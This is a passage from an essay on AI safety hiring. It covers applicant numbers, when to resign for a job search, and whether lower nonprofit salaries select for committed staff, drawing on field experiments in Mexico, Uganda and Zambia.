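A search that is worthwhile for the applicant may not be good for the field. Each extra applicant slightly improves the pool that employers choose from, but most applicants fail, and while they search they aren't donating or doing other useful work. In one version, where a few candidates are vastly better than the rest (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), extra applicants benefit the field until there are about 11,600, but people following their own interests would keep entering until there were about 178,000.

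These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. An earlier draft of the same model gave about 30,000 and more than 400,000 for a heavy-tailed case. The model also assumes employers always pick the best candidates, which they can't do, and no one has measured how talent is distributed.

The figures also don't mean that AI safety has too many applicants now. The model sets the number of jobs equal to the number one person can apply for, here 24, so 11,600 people is about 480 per job. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* mentioned 300 to 500 applicants per position, but many people apply for several, so the number of people per job is lower. In this heavy-tailed case the field could use more applicants. If good candidates are all fairly similar, it could already have too many. The commenter mainly complained that capable people eventually leave because they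 need a job, which can happen in either case.

### When to resign

The model comes with two pieces of advice. The first is to apply for a few roles before leaving a job. This is clearly right, because people can apply in the evenings while still earning a salary, and applying gives them a much better idea of p, the number they know least about. Jim's first 21 applications took about 80 hours, or four hours each. Getting to the work-test stage several times is a good sign even without an offer. In early 2025, employers paid Jim $1,510 for seven work tests.

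The second is to treat a refused transition grant as evidence against leaving, and not to quit without a grant. This is too strict as a general rule. Funders turn people down for reasons unrelated to ability. Coefficient, for example, prefers people who lack other funding, so a well-paid engineer with savings may learn little from a refusal. Selection is also noisy, since even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026).

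A rough calculation shows how much a grant refusal should matter. Suppose someone thinks she has a 30% chance of finding a job in six months, and that funders approve half the people who would succeed and a fifth of those who wouldn't. A refusal lowers her estimate to about 21%, and a grant raises it to about 52%. If she needs at least a 13% chance, she can still go ahead after a refusal, provided she has the savings. The Californian, who needs 41%, should go only if she gets the grant, which would also pay part of her costs.

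Employers sometimes agree to a few months of unpaid leave or a part-time contract, and both are better than resigning. Leave makes it much more likely that the old job will still be there, and part-time pay makes savings last longer. If the couple with $36,000 earned $2,000 a month after tax from part-time work, their savings would last 18 months instead of nine.

Anyone who does resign without an offer should decide before giving notice when they will start applying for ordinary jobs. For that couple, without part-time work, the date is six months after the last payday. They should keep to it even if an AI safety employer has just invited one of them to the fifth of eight hiring stages, since they can continue that process while applying elsewhere.

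## Whether lower pay selects for commitment

A family that needs $136,000 a year can't take a $120,000 operations job, however much the parents care about AI safety. Some people think a nonprofit shouldn't offer more even if it could, because people who accept less are more likely to share its goals, which recruiters in the field call value alignment (unrelated to the alignment of AI systems). Others reply that nonprofits mostly lose good staff by paying less. Effective altruists had much of this argument around 2022, when their organisations had plenty of money and were raising salaries. It could easily return if Anthropic's staff give away a lot of their new wealth.

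### The case for moderate pay

Staff in a small organisation make many decisions that nobody checks. A researcher who cares less about the mission may study the most interesting questions rather than the most important ones. An operations manager who cares less may hire similar people, who then do the same. One advocate of moderate pay had seen two people with different goals disrupt a group of ten so badly that some of its best members almost left. Recruiters can try to screen for altruism directly, but the advocate doubted they could tell a candidate who rates seven out of ten from one who rates eight.

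A modest salary could help screen for commitment. Accepting it would be a costly signal, meaning that it shows commitment because uncommitted people would find it too expensive. Someone who cares about the mission might give up $50,000 a year to work on it, but someone who only wants an interesting job probably won't.

The advocate later clarified that they were worried about organisations regularly paying more than about $150,000, or 120% of the market rate, not about salaries of around $80,000. They said pay should always cover the needs of staff and their dependants. They suggested paying up to 80% of the market rate, and a lower percentage for higher earners, perhaps 60% for someone who could earn $200,000. By that standard, METR's technical salaries are too high.

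The advocate allowed some exceptions. If a funder gives away $500 million a year, a chief executive who improves its grants by 1% adds $5 million, which could justify a salary of $4 million instead of $400,000. The advocate also allowed that people who expect dangerous AI soon might reasonably accept less committed staff to get more done. Many people in AI safety expect that, so this exception may apply to much of the field.

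*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* argues instead that competition between employers pushes salaries too high. If two groups want the same researcher, each can gain by offering her up to what her work is worth to it, which may be far more than she could earn elsewhere. Their bidding greatly raises her salary without giving the field another researcher, and new groups with small budgets lose out. The essay's preferred remedy is for funders to agree on a salary formula, or for employers to do so if funders don't. A lawyer who replied warned that an agreement between employers would very likely break American antitrust law, which applies to nonprofits too. Funders might take less legal risk by making a salary cap a condition of their grants.

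The bidding argument assumes that the researcher would have worked for one of these groups anyway. Another reply pointed out that many candidates have good offers outside the field, so an employer that underpays loses more by failing to recruit them than it saves on altruists who would have come for less. Altruists can also donate what they don't need, so overpaying them costs fairly little.

It is often hard to tell whether a job is overpaid. The essay's example was an office manager's job in New York at $85,000 to $100,000, when the usual salary there was about $55,000. But an office manager at Google made $85,000, according to one reply. Whether the job in the example was overpaid depends on whether the person could have got a job like the one at Google or only one at the usual salary.

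### Does accepting low pay show commitment?

One critic of the costly-signal argument thinks it confuses willingness to accept a low salary with commitment to choosing the most effective work. Some people care a great deal about effectiveness but won't accept low pay, while others, especially in ordinary charities, will accept low pay but have little interest in effectiveness. The advocate of moderate pay agreed that the two traits differ, but doubted that many people in the second group would apply to organisations with such unusual aims, whereas the critic thought a fair number did.

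The critic also cited survey research he had contributed to, which found a correlation of about 0.24 between willingness to help others, including distant strangers, and interest in helping them effectively. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for willingness to help has a 58% chance of being in the top half for interest in effectiveness, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

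Another researcher objected that 0.24 is quite large for personality research and that these measures can't support the critic's conclusion anyway. The survey's designers chose questions partly because the answers predicted interest in effective altruism, which could make the correlation too high or too low. A similar measure of altruism gave 0.39, which would raise the 58% to 63%. Neither measure asks about accepting a lower salary, and the critic acknowledged this about the one he used. The correlations are therefore weak evidence on whether lower pay selects for commitment, though the distinction between the traits still seems right.

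A bigger problem is that the same pay cut is much harder on some people than on others. Someone with rich parents can give up $50,000 a year fairly easily. Someone with student loans, high medical bills or a spouse who can't work may be unable to, however committed they are. The advocate wanted employers to pay staff with dependants more, but a commenter warned that employers generally can't legally set pay that way. Low pay also doesn't screen out people who accept it because they have no better offer.

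Mid-career people have higher salaries to give up and are more likely to have children and a mortgage. They also have the skills employers lacked. In 2018, leaders of effective altruist organisations said that the biggest gaps were in areas such as government and policy, AI, operations and management. In that year's survey and the previous one, nobody said that effective altruism as a whole needed more people who were extremely enthusiastic about it. These surveys are old and cover more than AI safety, but they suggest that commitment wasn't in short supply.

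Lower pay can increase the proportion of committed people among those willing to take a job, while reducing the number of committed people willing to take it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people are good enough for a job and half of them are strongly committed. At the market rate, 45 of the committed people and 45 of the others would take it. At a much lower salary, 30 of the committed people and 10 of the others would.

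| Method | Committed candidates left | Others left | Share committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market pay, no screening | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Low pay, no screening | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Market pay, with interviews | 36 | 13.5 | 73% |
| Low pay, with interviews | 24 | 3 | 89% |

The interviews here are mediocre, passing 80% of the committed candidates and 30% of the others. They still raise the share of committed candidates almost as much as low pay does, and they leave more committed people to choose from. Using both gives the highest share, which supports one commenter's view that low pay is useful as extra evidence, particularly once candidates have learned what interviewers like to hear. But using both leaves only 24 of the 50 committed candidates, and an employer that needs a rare skill may find that none of the 24 has it.

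### What each side would offer

Another contributor to the debate gave the example of a candidate who could earn $75,000 at other nonprofits or $150,000 in business, and suggested offering about $100,000. The other offers in this table come from applying each side's general rule to the same candidate.

| View | Offer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Don't bid above the candidate's alternatives | $75,000 or less if she would otherwise join another nonprofit, somewhat under $150,000 if she would go into business | Meaningful work makes up the difference |
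| Compete for people who are undecided | About $100,000 | She gives up $50,000 a year instead of $75,000 |
| Keep pay moderate | Up to $120,000 | 80% of the business salary still asks for some sacrifice |
| Pay for impact | Around $150,000, or more for an especially valuable job | A better hire is worth much more than the extra salary |

The advocate of moderate pay might offer this candidate more than the opponent of low pay would. They disagree much more about high earners. The Californian professional who makes $300,000 would get less than 60% of that salary on the moderate scale, or under $180,000.

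The case for paying $150,000 depends on how valuable the job is. If the work is worth $1 million a year to donors, raising the offer from $100,000 to $150,000 pays for itself when it brings in someone 5% better. But existing staff may resent a new colleague who earns much more than they do. About a third of respondents raised this concern in a 2017 survey of leaders in effective altruism. If nine existing staff need the same raise, the total cost is $500,000 a year, and the new person has to be 50% better to justify it.

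All this assumes that higher pay attracts better people. One sceptic asked for evidence that it brings new people into the field and doesn't just move the best candidates from one organisation to another. The critic of costly signals, who favours substantial pay, had only anecdotes as evidence and called for proper research. Economists have run experiments on the question, though not in AI safety.

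### Three field experiments

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studies a 2011 drive by Mexico's federal government to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The government offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at 41 others. Applicants took a three-hour exam that tested their reasoning and asked about their personality and motivation.

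The sites with higher pay attracted about 26% more applicants, a difference that could be due to chance. But they attracted more people who had earned over 5,500 pesos a month in their last job, an average of 5.9 per site compared with 2.9 at the lower-paying sites. Their applicants also did better on the reasoning test and scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about motivation for public service. However, they were about ten percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year, and about equally likely to have volunteered. Higher pay also raised the share of selected candidates who took the job from 43% to 58%, mainly because recruiters could reach more of them when they called several weeks later.

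This finding partly answers the sceptic, because higher pay did attract people who were used to earning more. It doesn't show whether they would otherwise have taken another public-service job, and Dal Bó and colleagues didn't measure how well the recruits did the work.

High pay had much worse results in Uganda. Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, describes a 2012 experiment with BRAC, a large development charity that was recruiting women as part-time health promoters. The promoters visited households to give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers, and they earned money by selling goods such as soap and salt. Across 315 villages, Deserranno randomly varied whether the recruitment leaflet gave the maximum that existing promoters earned (200,000 Ugandan shillings a month), the average (30,000) or the minimum (7,000). All three figures were true, and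 the actual terms were the same everywhere.

The high figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy instead of two. Compared with the low figure, it made women who had never volunteered in health three times as likely to apply, but made women who had volunteered 36% less likely to. When the recruits later had a chance to give privately to a health charity, those from the high-pay villages gave 55% less. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to leave within two years. Deserranno found that the more altruistic recruits generally did better work, including more household visits and more pre- and postnatal checks. The published version, *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019), reaches the same conclusion. BRAC has since changed its recruiting to emphasise the volunteering and play down the money, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment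 Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

Some women probably left because they were disappointed, since those who had read the 200,000-shilling figure mostly earned far less. But when Deserranno controlled for how altruistic the recruits were, the gap in departures shrank by 40%, so who applied seems to have mattered too.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of advertising career prospects rather than pay. When Zambia's government recruited community health workers in 48 districts in 2010, posters in a randomly chosen half of the districts emphasised the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer, while posters in the other half emphasised serving the community. None of the posters mentioned a salary, and everyone hired received the same training and career information.

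The career posters attracted applicants who were more able but less altruistic on average. But the hiring panels mainly chose the most able applicants, who were just as altruistic as the most able applicants in the other districts. The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of children under five who were underweight was 25% lower.

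Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model in which able people have better alternatives, so they apply only if they care about the work. In a simplified version, suppose the most that anyone would give up for a job is $50,000 a year. At a salary of $100,000, the most able applicant could earn $150,000 elsewhere, so she must be as committed as anyone. At $120,000, the most able applicant could earn $170,000 elsewhere and must be just as committed. But someone who could earn $130,000 elsewhere now has to give up only $10,000 instead of $30,000, so less committed people of middling ability will apply too. Raising the salary therefore doesn't make the people hired less committed if the employer picks the most able applicants, but it does if the employer picks more or less at random.

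### Do these results apply to AI safety?

Deserranno thinks the Ugandan result differs because neither BRAC nor the job was familiar in these villages. The job mixed health work with selling, and women took high earnings as a sign that it was mainly about selling. The Mexican and Zambian jobs were ordinary government posts, so applicants had less reason to infer anything about the work from the pay. She also notes that the Ugandan candidates differed little in education or income, so better pay had less scope to attract more able people.

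AI safety jobs share features with both sorts. Employers get many applicants and choose carefully, as in Zambia. But a lawyer or operations manager from outside the field may never have heard of the organisation, and a safety job at a frontier lab mixes a social purpose with a commercial one. An advertisement that leads with the salary could give those applicants the wrong impression. The employer can probably avoid this and still pay well by explaining the work properly.

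The people in these experiments were very different from experienced professionals moving into AI safety. The Mexican applicants were 27 on average, and only 14% had a job when they applied. In Zambia, just over half of those qualified to apply were out of work or doing unpaid work. None of the experiments looked at people with 15 years' experience deciding whether to take a large pay cut, and higher pay that attracts an unemployed graduate may have no effect on them.

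None of the three studies shows whether an organisation that pays more gets better work from the people it hires. Only the Mexico study varied the actual salary, and it didn't measure the work. The Uganda and Zambia studies did, but they varied only what the leaflets and posters emphasised. Together, the three studies suggest that higher pay sometimes attracts less committed staff, but not always.

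### When funders pay more than the groups they fund

Recent complaints have focused more on who offers high pay than on high pay in general. The former chief economist of IDinsight, a nonprofit that does research on global development, described a steady loss of top staff to funders, including Coefficient Giving and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Rethink Priorities, a research group where the economist is a board member, has had the same problem. Funders usually have more money to spend on staff, while nonprofits' top salaries are public in the United States, and high ones may put donors off. The economist has also found giving money away easier and more fun than raising it.

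A commenter on *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid* argued that higher salaries guide people towards the most valuable jobs. This doesn't work well if funders pay more just because they can. A good programme director who becomes a grantmaker may do more good, since so few people in the field assess AI safety grants, but the higher salary isn't evidence that they will. If funders also capped salaries at the groups they support, as the essay's remedy might require, the pay gap between funders and those groups would widen.

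A Coefficient grantmaker replied that Coefficient compares its pay with pay at other foundations and in similar jobs. It has also begun offering modest severance to staff who leave voluntarily, so that they don't feel trapped by a good salary. Several colleagues had recently moved to lower-paid jobs at other nonprofits, but the grantmaker couldn't say whether more would leave if Coefficient paid less. Severance should help someone through a job search or the first months on a lower salary, but the new job will still pay less every year after that. Funders could do more by giving their grantees enough to pay competitively.

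Selecting for commitment still has supporters. In the discussion of *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, one commenter called commitment filters underrated, but granted that family obligations would block some people no matter how committed they were. Instead of using lower pay as a filter, employers could look at what candidates have already done, such as volunteering or months of evening study. This is fairer to people who need a decent salary, though it still disadvantages parents of small children, who have few free evenings.
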